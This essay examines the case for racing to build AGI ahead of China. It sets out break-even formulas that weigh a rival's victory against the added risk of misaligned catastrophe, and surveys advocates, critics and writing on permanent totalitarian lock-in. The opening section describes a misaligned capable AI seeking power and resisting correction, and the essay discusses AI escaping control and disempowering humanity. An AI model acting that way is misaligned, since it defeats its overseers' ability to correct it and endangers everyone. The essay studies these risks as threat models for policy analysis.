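# Rival AGI victory versus misalignment risk: the comparison behind calls to race

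## The judgment that calls to race depend on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as capable as skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. In the 2020s some investors, AI executives and government advisers, most of them American, began to argue that the United States should build AGI before China does. An authoritarian government that got AGI first could use it to dominate everybody else. But racing to prevent this could lead somebody to build AI that nobody can control. The case for racing depends on the judgment, whether or not its supporters state it, that preventing the first outcome is worth a greater risk of the second.

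Superintelligence is AI far beyond the human level. AGI might lead to it quickly if AI systems took over AI research and each generation sped up work on the next, a process called an intelligence explosion. An AI system is aligned, roughly, if it acts as its designers or users intend, and misaligned if it pursues goals that nobody intended. Misalignment in a weak system is a defect that people can deal with by switching the system off, but it is more serious in a very capable system. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so a system with the wrong goals has reason to seek power and resist correction. "Misaligned catastrophe" is the worst case, in which such systems permanently disempower or kill humanity.

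A decisive strategic advantage is a technological lead large enough to let its holder dominate every other actor. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, writing in 2014, had "complete world domination" in mind. "Rival victory" means that an authoritarian competitor builds AGI first, keeps control of it and gains such an advantage. If the rival builds AGI first but loses control of it, the outcome counts as a misalignment catastrophe instead.

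Racing means developing AI mainly to reach AGI before a competitor, and accepting less caution in exchange for speed. Restraint means any slower or more cautious policy, from using part of a lead for safety work to halting development entirely. Giving up the contest is only the most extreme form of restraint, which is easy to forget when the choice is described as winning or losing.

### The calls to race

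The bluntest statement of this judgment, and one of the earliest, is an essay that Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, published on the firm's website in June 2023. He dismissed four supposed dangers of AI (killer machines, harmful content, mass unemployment and inequality) and thought a fifth, misuse by criminals and hostile states, manageable. "The single greatest risk of AI", he wrote, is that China "wins global AI dominance" and the West does not. A month later Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that the Chinese Communist Party would then give other authoritarian rulers the means to run "a perpetual A.I.-enforced authoritarian state". The word "perpetual" is important because it describes what writers on the subject call lock-in, in which advanced AI makes a state of affairs, such as one regime's rule, permanent or nearly so.

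Andreessen gives misalignment risk no weight in the comparison. He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error" because, in his view, AI is mathematics and code, has no goals, and will no more come alive than a toaster will. If he is right, there is no misalignment risk to weigh against a rival's victory. But a reader who thinks the danger is real, even if small, cannot simply adopt his conclusion, because he reached it without comparing the two risks.

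Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, did take the danger seriously. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argued that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage, because billions of automated scientists and engineers could fit decades of military progress into a few years. His example was the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had technology twenty to thirty years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a few months might be enough in a fast intelligence explosion. He argued that even nuclear weapons would not save the losing side,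 because better sensors would find its submarines, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage its launchers, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every missile.

He conceded that nobody knows the limits of science or the frictions that might slow all this down, and that he did not know the intentions of the Chinese leadership, which might even behave responsibly. He still concluded that "the United States must win", because if America and its allies lose, "we risk it all". On misalignment, he expected extreme safety risks around the intelligence explosion and argued that a comfortable lead would leave time to deal with them.

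That October Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*. His version favors an alliance rather than a single nation. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes him as wanting a coalition of democracies to "use AI to achieve robust military superiority", with an "eternal 1991" as the result, a reference to the year the Soviet Union dissolved and left the United States without an equal. Amodei calls the strategy the "entente", a label that Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, traces to him and to the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Tegmark thinks the strategy is fundamentally flawed and against American security interests, regardless of one's ethics.

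In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, made 32 recommendations in its annual report. The top one, MeriTalk reported, was a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered* reprinted two of the measures the Commission proposed. Congress would give the executive branch authority and money for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the secretary of defense would give items in the AI supply chain a "DX rating", a mark of national priority in defence procurement. Both measures would speed up development without addressing whether the resulting system stays under control.

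*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper by one of the Commission's own analysts, restates the Commission's definition of its target as systems that are as good as or better than humans across all cognitive domains and would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The first half of that definition describes AGI, but the second describes something much closer to superintelligence. The difference matters because the case for a decisive advantage is stronger for superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman point out that with AGI, a country might gain most by spreading the technology through its economy, and being first to build it might count for less.

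On July 23, 2025, the Trump administration released *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. Asia Times quotes the plan's opening lines, which say the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" and compare it with the space race. Carvao (2025) reported that President Trump called the matter a national security imperative in his preamble. David Sacks, the White House's AI and crypto adviser, said the country had to win to remain the leading economic and military power, in a statement reproduced in Katten's *White House Reveals AI Action Plan*.

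*America's AI Action Plan* uses the language of racing, but for a prize other than superintelligence. Asia Times quotes it as promising that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. According to the White House's page for the plan, its international part concerns exporting American systems, hardware and standards to allies and countering Chinese influence in international bodies. Half a year before the plan, Katzke and Futerman had already distinguished seeking a general technological lead over China, which they took to be the dominant view in American politics, from racing to superintelligence. A government can seek that lead without joining a race to superintelligence. Coming second threatens a country's survival only if the loser can never catch up, and a plan to sell more chips and set more standards does not depend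 on that premise.

### Four assumptions, and a fifth

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, find four assumptions behind the view that a country should race. They oppose racing but grant all four assumptions for much of their argument, so they have little motive to caricature them.

1. Building AGI soon is technically feasible.
2. Whoever controls AGI while competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage.
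3. A nation's security and prosperity depend crucially on who gets that advantage.
4. Some other actor is racing already, or probably will.

The belief that AGI is feasible soon makes racing seem urgent, since few people would sacrifice much today for a contest a century away. For AGI to give a decisive advantage, it has to automate most labour, large groups of AGI systems then have to speed up research, growth and decision-making, and the resulting economic and technological superiority has to turn into military superiority. Katzke and Futerman add that the leap in military capability has to be very rapid, since gradual gains leave other states time to keep pace, and that it has to defeat nuclear deterrence, since a country that can still retaliate is not at anyone's mercy. The claim that it matters who wins draws on the fear that an authoritarian state could achieve lasting world domination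 and abolish free elections. The claim about the other side's behaviour is factual and disputed. Luong describes a Chinese strategy that aims more at adoption across industry than at a single breakthrough model.

The four assumptions do not by themselves imply that the United States should race. An official could accept all of them, think that a Chinese victory would be dreadful, and still consistently see no reason to race, because she thinks a race would very probably end with nobody in control of anything. The case for racing needs a fifth assumption, that rival victory is worse than the added misalignment risk. Because that wording compares an outcome with a risk, it is more precise to say that the reduction in the chance of rival victory is worth more than the increase in the chance of misaligned catastrophe. This comparison can be written as an inequality.

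The payoff table that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use to illustrate the racing view contains this assumption, though they do not list it. Two powers, A and B, each choose whether to race. The table shows A's payoffs, and B's are the mirror image. Only the order of the numbers matters.

| | B does not race | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not race** | 3 | 0 |
| **A races** | 4 | 2 |

Whatever B does, A does better by racing (4 against 3 if B holds back, 2 against 0 if B races). The same holds for B, so both race and get 2 each, although both could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The right-hand column puts 2 on a race between both powers and 0 on holding back alone. Anyone who accepts these values has already judged that the dangers of the race, including misalignment, are preferable to the danger of domination by B. To account for the catastrophic risks of racing, Dung and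 Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the 2 to a 1, which still leaves racing the better reply to a rival that races. But in a footnote they set aside the possibility that outcomes such as human extinction are substantially worse than an adversary's decisive advantage. If that possibility is included and the value of the mutual race falls below zero, holding back becomes the better reply to a racing rival, even though nothing on the list of four has changed.

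The 0 also includes misalignment risk, because B may lose control of its own AGI while A looks on, so the fifth assumption concerns only the risk that A's racing *adds*. Katzke and Futerman observe that a system able to overwhelm a superpower's armed forces would, if it escaped control, threaten the existence of the state that built it. Insisting more strongly on the decisive advantage therefore doesn't help the case for racing, because it makes both a rival's victory and a loss of control look worse and leaves the comparison between them undecided.

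Advocates of racing sometimes defend the fifth assumption, though they seldom describe it that way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report the argument that alignment research advances mainly when researchers have more capable systems to study and to use as assistants, so slowing down would slow that research too and bring little benefit. Aschenbrenner's appeal to a comfortable lead serves a similar purpose. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the website of the US Marine Corps University, urges the "Free World" both to win the AGI race and to avert the existential risks that any winner would still face. Both goals are reasonable, but pursuing one may set back the other.

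### The nation's interest and humanity's

Calling one outcome "worse" also requires saying for whom it is worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define the racing view as the claim that a country should race if doing so is in its national self-interest. A moral version, on the usual understanding that everybody's welfare counts, needs the further claim that this country's victory would be much better for the world. Someone might believe this because they think liberal democracies are less likely to abuse a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against the national version because it is less demanding, and hold that the same arguments undermine the moral one.

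How much worse a misaligned catastrophe is than a rival victory can depend on whose interests count. For an American who cares only about the United States, subjection to a foreign power may be nearly as bad as any outcome could be, and a misaligned catastrophe, which also ends the country, may look only somewhat worse. For someone who counts all of humanity, the gap is probably wider. Billions of people go on living after a rival victory, many of them in the rival's own country and many more under governments that were never democratic, while a misaligned catastrophe spares nobody. Lock-in can narrow that gap if the rival's rule would be cruel enough and last as long as humanity does. A reader could therefore accept the national case for racing and reject the moral one while using the same probabilities for both.

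The published statements do not always keep the two apart. Sacks's statement is purely national. Andreessen worries about "our way of life", which covers only the West. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, both say that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI first, which is a claim about the world. Aschenbrenner makes both kinds of argument. He wants America to win, but he does not rest this on a belief that "our values are better". He says he does not know what the right values are, and that he trusts societies that can experiment and correct their errors. A dictator with superintelligence could put an end to that everywhere. Someone with no attachment to the United States could accept this argument.

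Nearly all of this literature is written from the American side, with China as the rival. But a strategist in Beijing can use the national version of the argument too, by granting the same four assumptions, treating an American-led "eternal 1991" as the rival victory, and concluding that China must race. Katzke and Futerman note that statements such as Amodei's give the Chinese and Russian governments clear reason to fear for their security. The moral version is harder to transfer because it includes a claim about which system of government would make better use of unrivalled power, and a Chinese advocate would have to defend the opposite claim. At most one of these claims can be right, and possibly neither is. Katzke and Futerman think that a successful American project would probably undermine the liberal democracy it was meant to protect.

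## The comparison written as an inequality

Comparing a rival victory with a misaligned catastrophe requires valuing both on the same scale. Here a misaligned catastrophe is worth 0, and a victory for one's own side with AI under control is worth 1. The rival-world value, v, is the value of a rival victory on this scale.

A person can find her own v by imagining a choice between a certain rival victory and a lottery in which her own side wins with some probability and a misaligned catastrophe happens otherwise. If she would enter the lottery only when the chance of winning is above 80%, her v is 0.8. If she would enter however small the chance of winning, her v is 0. If she would prefer even a certain catastrophe to a rival victory, her v is below 0.

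Models of AI races have used a number like this for more than a decade. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first AI, with a degree of "enmity" towards one another. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that an enmity of 0.4 means a competitor regards another's win as 40% as bad as a disaster, which is a v of 0.6. Enmity cannot exceed 1, so the model cannot represent anyone who thinks a rival's victory is worse than a disaster.

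Putting catastrophe at 0 does not make it harmless, any more than 0 °C means an absence of heat. Other writers put the zero elsewhere, and their figures need converting. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give a state 1 for winning safely, 1 − W for losing safely and −C for an uncontrolled superintelligence, where W is the size of the winner's advantage and C the cost of losing control. To convert, divide the distance from catastrophe up to a safe loss by the distance from catastrophe up to a safe win:

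v = (1 − W + C) / (1 + C)

Suppose the winner takes everything, so W = 1. If catastrophe does no harm beyond the lost prize (C = 0), then v = 0, but if C = 4, then v = 0.8. Someone can therefore call a rival victory a total loss for her country and still hold a fairly high v, because she thinks a misaligned catastrophe is much worse.

### When racing guarantees victory

Slogans about winning and losing suggest that a country is certain to beat its rival if it races and certain to lose if it holds back. Let m be the chance of misaligned catastrophe if the country holds back, including the chance that the rival loses control of its own AGI. Racing raises this chance to m + Δ, where Δ is the added misalignment risk.

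Under racing, one's own side wins unless there is a catastrophe, so the expected value is the chance of avoiding one, 1 − m − Δ. Under restraint the rival wins unless there is a catastrophe, so the expected value is (1 − m)v. Racing is better when

1 − m − Δ > (1 − m)v

and, rearranged, when

Δ < (1 − m)(1 − v).

Racing is justified only if the risk it adds is smaller than the chance of avoiding catastrophe under restraint multiplied by the value lost when the rival wins instead of one's own side. That product is the break-even risk.

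If m = 10% and v = 0.8, the break-even risk is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, or 18 percentage points. At v = 0.5 it is 45 points. These inputs and the others below are illustrative, not estimates. On these terms, someone who thinks a rival victory would preserve four-fifths of what matters should let the chance of catastrophe rise from 10% to almost 28% to prevent that victory.

At v = 0, the break-even risk is 90 percentage points, which brings the total risk to 100%. If v is below 0, racing is better even if it makes catastrophe certain. The Cold War slogan "better dead than red" expresses a v below 0.

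### When neither policy settles who wins

These figures are so high largely because of the forced choice. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that at most one party can win a race, and it may not be the United States. Restraint doesn't guarantee defeat either, since a country may give up only part of its lead.

Let w be a country's chance of reaching AGI first if it shows restraint, and g how much racing raises that chance, so a country that races is first with probability w + g. Assume for now that the risk of catastrophe is the same whoever wins, and that one side or the other wins in every future without a catastrophe.

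If there is no catastrophe, a restrained country gets at least v, and with probability w it gets the further 1 − v that separates its own victory from the rival's. The average is v + w(1 − v). For a country that races, the average is v + (w + g)(1 − v). Multiplying each by the chance of avoiding catastrophe gives the condition for racing:

(1 − m − Δ)[v + (w + g)(1 − v)] > (1 − m)[v + w(1 − v)]

The two square brackets differ only by g(1 − v). Collecting the terms in Δ and dividing by the left-hand bracket gives

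Δ < (1 − m) × g(1 − v) / [v + (w + g)(1 − v)].

The division requires the bracket to be positive, which it is unless v is very far below 0. Setting w = 0 and g = 1 gives the forced choice again.

Suppose that m is 10% as before, that a restrained United States has a 60% chance of being first, and that racing adds 20 points to that chance. At v = 0.8, g(1 − v) is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and the bracket is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. The break-even risk is therefore 0.9 × 0.04 / 0.96 = 0.0375, or 3.75 points. As a check, restraint is worth 0.9 × 0.92 = 0.828, and racing with 3.75 points of added risk is worth 0.8625 × 0.96 = 0.828.

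At v = 0.5, the break-even risk is 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.1, or 10 points, and both policies are then worth 0.72. Dropping the forced choice cuts the break-even risk from 18 points to 3.75 in the first case and from 45 to 10 in the second, even though the estimates of how bad the rival would be are unchanged.

The table gives the break-even risk in percentage points for several values of v and g. m is 10% in every column, and w is 60% in every column except the last. When w is 60%, a gain of 40 points means that racing makes victory certain unless there is a catastrophe.

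| Rival-world value v | g = 5 points | g = 20 points | g = 40 points | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 3.75 | 7.2 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 10 | 18 | 45 |
| 0 | 6.9 | 22.5 | 36 | 90 |
| −0.5 | 14.2 | 38.6 | 54 | any risk |

In the bottom row, a rival victory is worse than extinction (v = −0.5), but racing for a 20-point gain is still the worse policy if it adds more than 38.6 points of risk. The restrained country still has a 60% chance of winning, which a catastrophe would destroy. Restraint as a whole becomes no better than catastrophe only when v falls to −w/(1 − w), which is −1.5 here. Preferring extinction to a rival victory therefore settles the matter by itself only for someone who is sure that restraint would lead to a rival victory.

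### What moves the break-even risk

The formula multiplies the badness of a rival victory, 1 − v, by g, the gain in the chance of winning from racing, so both matter equally. Two officials might both put the chance of winning under restraint at 60%. One thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as a misaligned catastrophe (v = 0), but that racing would raise the chance of winning by only 5 points. The other thinks a Chinese victory would be much less bad (v = 0.8) and that racing would make an American victory certain. Their break-even risks are almost equal, at 6.9 and 7.2 points respectively, and the official who fears a Chinese victory less should accept slightly more risk.

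*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND Corporation, 2025) uses the same product in its model. Two equally matched countries each choose a cautious or an accelerated programme. The first to build AGI gets A, the other gets B, and both lose c if either accelerates. If x is a cautious country's chance of beating an accelerated one, a country gains by accelerating against a cautious rival when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. Here 0.5 − x is the increase in its chance of winning, and A − B is the gap between winning and losing. A description of life under a rival's AGI is evidence only about that gap, however vivid or accurate it is.

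The other side of the inequality includes only the risk that racing *adds*. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) analyses a race between two players in which the expected loss from catastrophe is the same for the player who deploys AGI first and the player who comes second. This loss drops out when a player compares the two positions, and Tan concludes that even an enormous disaster would not deter anybody from deploying. He calls this the "cancellation effect". Likewise, if Δ is zero in the formula here, racing is better for any positive g and any v below 1, no matter how likely or how terrible the catastrophe is. A critic of racing therefore has to show that racing makes AGI more dangerous, not just that AGI is dangerous.

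The baseline risk m still affects the comparison, because who wins matters only in futures where people keep control of AI. With v = 0.5, w = 60% and g = 20 points, the break-even risk is 10 points when m is 10%, 5.6 when m is 50% and 2.2 when m is 80%. This counts against the fatalistic argument that people who are probably doomed have little to lose by racing, since they also have little to gain. In all three cases, racing breaks even when it removes one-ninth of the remaining chance of avoiding catastrophe. A pessimist and an optimist who agree on the proportion racing would remove should therefore reach the same verdict, even though the pessimist's figure in percentage points is much smaller.

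A country's break-even risk also depends on its position in the race. Suppose a strategist in Beijing values a Chinese victory at 1 and an American one at 0.5. She thinks that a restrained China would have a 20% chance of being first and that racing would add 20 points. With m at 10%, her break-even risk is 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.7, or 12.9 points. For her American counterpart, who starts from a 60% chance, it is 10 points. The country that is behind expects less from a future without catastrophe, so it gives up less by endangering that future. Roussel and colleagues similarly find that catastrophe has to be worse for the laggard than for the leader before pausing is worthwhile.

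Someone who doesn't know v exactly can use her average estimate, if her doubts about v are unrelated to her estimates of who will win and how likely catastrophe is. Suppose she gives a 90% chance to v being 0.8 and a 10% chance to a locked-in tyranny so cruel that v is −5. Her average is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.22. In the case with a 60% chance of winning and a gain of 20 points, using this average instead of 0.8 raises the break-even risk from 3.75 points to 16.6. A small probability of something much worse than extinction can therefore affect the result more than her beliefs about the likelier rival world. She should also account for the chance of tyranny if her own side wins.

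The formula can also be solved for v. If racing adds 5 points of risk and the other inputs stay the same, racing is the better policy only for someone whose v is below about 0.74. If it adds 10 points, v has to be below 0.5. A person can therefore reach nearly any verdict by choosing the inputs to suit it. The LessWrong post *China won't win the AI race* grants that a somewhat careful choice of parameters can yield an argument for racing where coordination is impossible. The post calls that argument "sloppy" and criticizes people who use it for showing no regret at having to race.

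### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out the risk of war. According to Rendall and colleagues, a race would encourage states to automate military decisions, perhaps including nuclear launches, and would make the balance of power harder to judge. It would also worsen tension over Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips. A state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage has a motive to attack first. Rendall and colleagues doubt that governments would act on that motive soon, because policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both leading countries have nuclear weapons, but they think a visible intelligence explosion could change this. Each point of war risk that racing adds reduces the break-even risk by one point for anyone who considers nuclear war as bad as a misaligned catastrophe, and by less for anyone who considers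 it less bad.

The formula also treats catastrophe as equally likely whoever wins. If a rival's AGI is more likely to escape control than one's own, each point of g also lowers the chance of catastrophe, and racing can be worth more than the formula implies. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". It grows with the severity of the catastrophe, so the people most frightened of misalignment may feel it most strongly. If one's own side is less careful than the rival, racing can be worth less than the formula implies. At least one side is mistaken if both believe they are the more careful.

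The rival's reaction also matters. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* observes that advocates of racing commonly claim China would race whatever the United States did. If that is true, they can treat g as fixed. If China would speed up in response, g is smaller than it looks and Δ is larger.

The formula assumes that somebody builds AGI, so it leaves out the possibility that both sides hold back and nobody does. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, calculates the break-even chance of doom for that case. If a world without AGI is worth 0, winning is worth W and doom is worth −D, then building alone is better than a mutual pause only when the chance of doom is below W/(W + D). When doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the limit is 10%. How bad it would be to lose doesn't affect this limit, because nobody loses the race in either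 case.

In the post's basic case, losing is as bad as winning is good, and doom is nine times as bad as losing. On the scale used here, a rival victory is then worth 0.8 and a world without AGI 0.9. Someone with these values would accept a risk of up to 20% to avoid a certain rival victory, but only up to 10% if the alternative were a pause that held. A commenter on the post objects that winning might be as good as doom is bad, since the winner could direct the resources of a large part of the universe. The limit would then be 50%.

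The danger also may not end once somebody has won. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that catastrophe can come at many stages, some long after the first AGI, so m and Δ have to cover the whole period, not just the end of the race. A losing country might also still build its own system. Roussel and colleagues list this among the limits of their model, in which the race stops when one state succeeds.

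Finally, one's own victory may be worth less than its supporters think. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a group or individual controlling an aligned AGI could use it for world domination. They also describe a slower failure in which AI systems do what their users want, but competition leads people to hand over more and more decisions until they no longer control their own institutions. Suppose an official values her country's victory at 1 and the rival's at 0.5, then lowers her country's to 0.8. Because the formula sets her own country's victory at 1, she has to rescale v to 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. With a 60% chance of winning and a gain of 20 points, her break-even risk falls from 10 points to 7.3. If she decided the two victories were equally good, v would be 1 and the break-even risk would be zero.

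## How bad a world led by a rival's AGI would be

Estimating v requires judging what the winner would do with unrivalled power, how long its rule would last, and whose lives and liberties count. People who agree on all the facts can still differ widely on the last of these. Published opinions range from the loss of nearly everything worth having to an outcome little worse than an American victory.

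Panickssery's *China Derangement Syndrome* separates three fears about China that American writers often conflate. A stronger China might overthrow Western governments, gain so much wealth and prestige that much of the world copies its institutions, or only become too strong for the United States to overthrow the Chinese government. Only the first could put v anywhere near zero, and Panickssery thinks that fear is unfounded. As far as he can tell, China has never attacked a country that did not border it and, unlike Britain, America and the Soviet Union, has no tradition of crusading abroad for an ideology.

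Critics answer that a country can conquer most of a continent by attacking one neighbour after another. They add that peace and trade made China rich, so even an ambitious China would have kept the peace. Panickssery concedes that a European in 1895 would have been wrong to ignore American industry just because America had almost no army. China's record is weak evidence about what Beijing would do with a decisive strategic advantage, because it comes from a period when other states could resist, and after a rival victory they could not.

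### Why the regime might never end

The economist Bryan Caplan made a version of the lock-in argument that does not depend on AGI. In extracts from a book chapter posted on Econlib (2005), he noted that the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived. Hitler's fell to foreign armies in less than thirteen years. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives and began to introduce markets. Caplan asked whether such regimes are inherently short-lived or the world was lucky. He thought that if it was luck, and later rulers can learn from these failures, totalitarianism is one of the most important catastrophic risks.

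Caplan argues that a regime outlasts its founder only if the next leaders are equally committed, and that leaders tend to lose their commitment when they see freer countries doing better. A government could hide those countries from its future leaders, but it would then fall dangerously behind the freer countries. He concluded that the developments to fear are technologies that solve this succession problem and political movement towards a world government, since a world government would leave no freer country for its leaders to compare with their own.

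A regime that won the race to AGI could be hard to remove or change. Its ruler could instruct AI systems to carry on his policies after his death, or use new medicine to live longer, and the beliefs of his successors would then matter less. No foreign power would remain to defeat the regime, as the Allies defeated Hitler, or to show its people a better way to live.

AI could also free a ruler from depending on his own people. Soldiers, policemen and informers can refuse orders or change sides, but automated surveillance and autonomous weapons would let a government manage with far fewer of them. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a briefing from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, adds that lie detection would help a regime keep everyone except true believers out of its service. Ordinary citizens would lose their leverage too. In an interview Robert Wiblin recorded in August 2025,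 the computer scientist David Duvenaud argued that once AI can do everything people do, and more cheaply, citizens become a liability to the state. They can still protest, but governments that restrict civil liberties may then have an advantage over those that do not.

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman conclude that AGI-based institutions could competently pursue a wide variety of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Even without enemies, a regime run by humans can drift from its founders' aims over the centuries, as officials die and their successors reinterpret the founding documents. An institution run by AI could store exact digital copies of its AI systems, goals included, in many places and correct any errors. If a dispute arose about what the founders wanted, it could run an original copy and ask it. *The trajectory of the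 future could soon get set in stone*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, adds that new technology would stop upsetting the balance of power once civilisation had invented everything important. If people had settled other star systems by then, these might be so easy to defend that nobody could ever dislodge their owners.

If these arguments are right, a determined regime could make itself permanent, but it might not want to, or might leave its successors free to change course. In a passage from *The Precipice* (2020) that 80,000 Hours quotes, the philosopher Toby Ord also notes that technology has given rebels new tools, such as the internet and encrypted messages. He claims only "a credible chance" that the balance will shift towards control. Because encrypted messages are not much help against an army of machines, rebels would probably fare worse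 after a rival victory.

The one well-known probability comes from Caplan, who on Econlib (2008) gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand. 80,000 Hours thinks the risk is much lower, but it describes his figure as the chance of *perpetual* totalitarianism, a stronger claim than he made. Neither estimate can be used as the chance of lock-in after a rival victory, because in most of the ways Caplan's scenario could fail, no government takes over the world, and a rival victory would already have produced a government that could.

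Caplan also warned that exaggerated fears of doom could become the excuse for such a government. His warning applies to any restraint that would need a powerful global authority to enforce it, since that authority might become the tyranny that advocates of racing want to prevent.

Ord counts a dystopia as an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, if entering it closes off almost all of humanity's chances of a worthy future, even if the regime eventually falls. If those chances are intact when it falls, Ord calls it a "dark age". Two thousand years of tyranny followed by a full recovery would therefore be a dark age. Someone who cares mainly about the next million years could give it a v close to 1, even though the eighty generations who lived under it would never see the recovery.

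### Life under rulers with nothing to fear

A tolerable regime wouldn't become bad just by being permanent, though a bad one would become worse. The most direct evidence about Chinese rule is life in China now, which for most people is far from the worst in the world. In the World Happiness Report, where people rate their own lives from 0 to 10, China scores 5.9 and ranks 68th of 147 countries. Taiwan scores 6.7, South Korea 6.0 and Indonesia 5.6. A 2023 Ipsos survey put China first in the world, but Ipsos interviewed people only online and so missed much of the poorer half of the population.

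The happiness figures are averages, and minorities can fare much worse. In the LessWrong discussion *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* (CCP is the Chinese Communist Party and USG the US government), one participant describes the police state in Xinjiang, where most of China's Uyghurs live, as beyond anything the United States has done to its own citizens. The figures also reflect how a government treats its own nationals, while most people living under a victorious rival would be foreigners to it. The treatment of Uyghurs and Tibetans may be a better guide to these foreigners' prospects than the treatment of the majority in Shanghai.

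Repression would arguably ease. Governments police speech because it can lead to revolt, and they would lose that reason if everybody knew revolt was impossible. A regime with tiny drones that could disable anyone who turned violent might let people say what they liked. Davidson (2025) similarly argues in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* that many cruel people are cruel because it gets them something, and that an individual who used AI to seize the world would have less to gain from cruelty, being secure and surrounded by abundance.

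History gives this argument only limited support. Caplan's chapter, *The totalitarian threat* (2008), says that twentieth-century totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians, and that only a small fraction of their brutality was needed to keep them in power. The main purpose of the brutality was to turn selfish human beings into willing servants of the state. A government with that aim has no reason to stop once it feels safe, and AI would give it better tools. A commenter on *China won't win the AI race* suggests that the Party could use AI to enforce loyalty and automate ideological conformity, and that AI might do this better than people. Deng's reforms are a counterexample, since a firmly established party did loosen its hold. But China was then poor and had much to gain by learning from competitors that were ahead of it, a motive it would no longer have after a rival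 victory.

Abundance is the other reason for a high v. If AGI makes an economy many times richer, a government could give everybody on Earth a comfortable life for a small share of its output, and even a mildly benevolent one might do so. One participant in the *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* discussion expects Beijing to share this wealth more equally than Washington would, and rates equal distribution at least a hundred times as important as free speech. Another replies that Xi Jinping opposes what he calls "welfarism", prefers spending on industry to giving consumers money, and thinks hardship builds character, but credits him with a real concern for equality, shown in his campaigns against poverty and corruption. AI might also give planners far better information, which could prevent central planning disasters like the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward.

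This optimism depends on goodwill. A state that needs workers and taxpayers has to keep them alive and fairly healthy whatever it thinks of them, but Duvenaud argues that an AGI-run state would not need them. People without votes or economic value would then live on whatever their rulers chose to give. In experiments where one person divides money and the other has no say, many people do give some away, but no such experiment has tested how people would divide the wealth of a planet. A writer who is neither American nor Chinese opened the LessWrong discussion by asking what a non-citizen could expect from either government, and how much worse Chinese goodwill would be than American goodwill. Some commenters replied that courts, a free press and elections would give Americans several chances to change course before anything became permanent.

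### Decent lives and a lost future

A utilitarian who thinks mainly about the far future can expect people under Chinese rule to live well and still put v very low. Over millions of years, civilisation might include trillions of people or digital minds, and the best possible future could be enormously better than a fairly good one. Nobody yet knows what the best future looks like. Past moral progress came from giving weight to those whom the powerful had ignored, such as peasants, women, ethnic minorities and, more recently, animals. People may make similar discoveries in the future, for example about how to treat digital minds.

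The argument then holds that open societies are better at making such discoveries, because people with strange ideas can publish them, win converts and eventually change the law. A China that controlled the future would probably concentrate power in one person or a few, and the insights they missed might never be found. Taiwan shares much of the mainland's cultural heritage but has become far more liberal and pluralistic, so the obstacle seems to be the system of government, not Chinese culture. On this view, the persecution of minorities today, however terrible, hardly affects the total value of the future, because almost everyone who will ever live has yet to be born.

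Some of the evidence for this is weak. Western readers who hear little about Chinese moral philosophy may not be reading it. The Mohists of ancient China judged actions by their consequences and argued for impartial concern more than two thousand years before the English utilitarians. China comes last in one ranking of 24 major countries by charitable giving, at 0.03% of GDP against 1.44% in the United States, but many Chinese people see such help as the job of families or the government. And Western concern for animals has not prevented factory farming.

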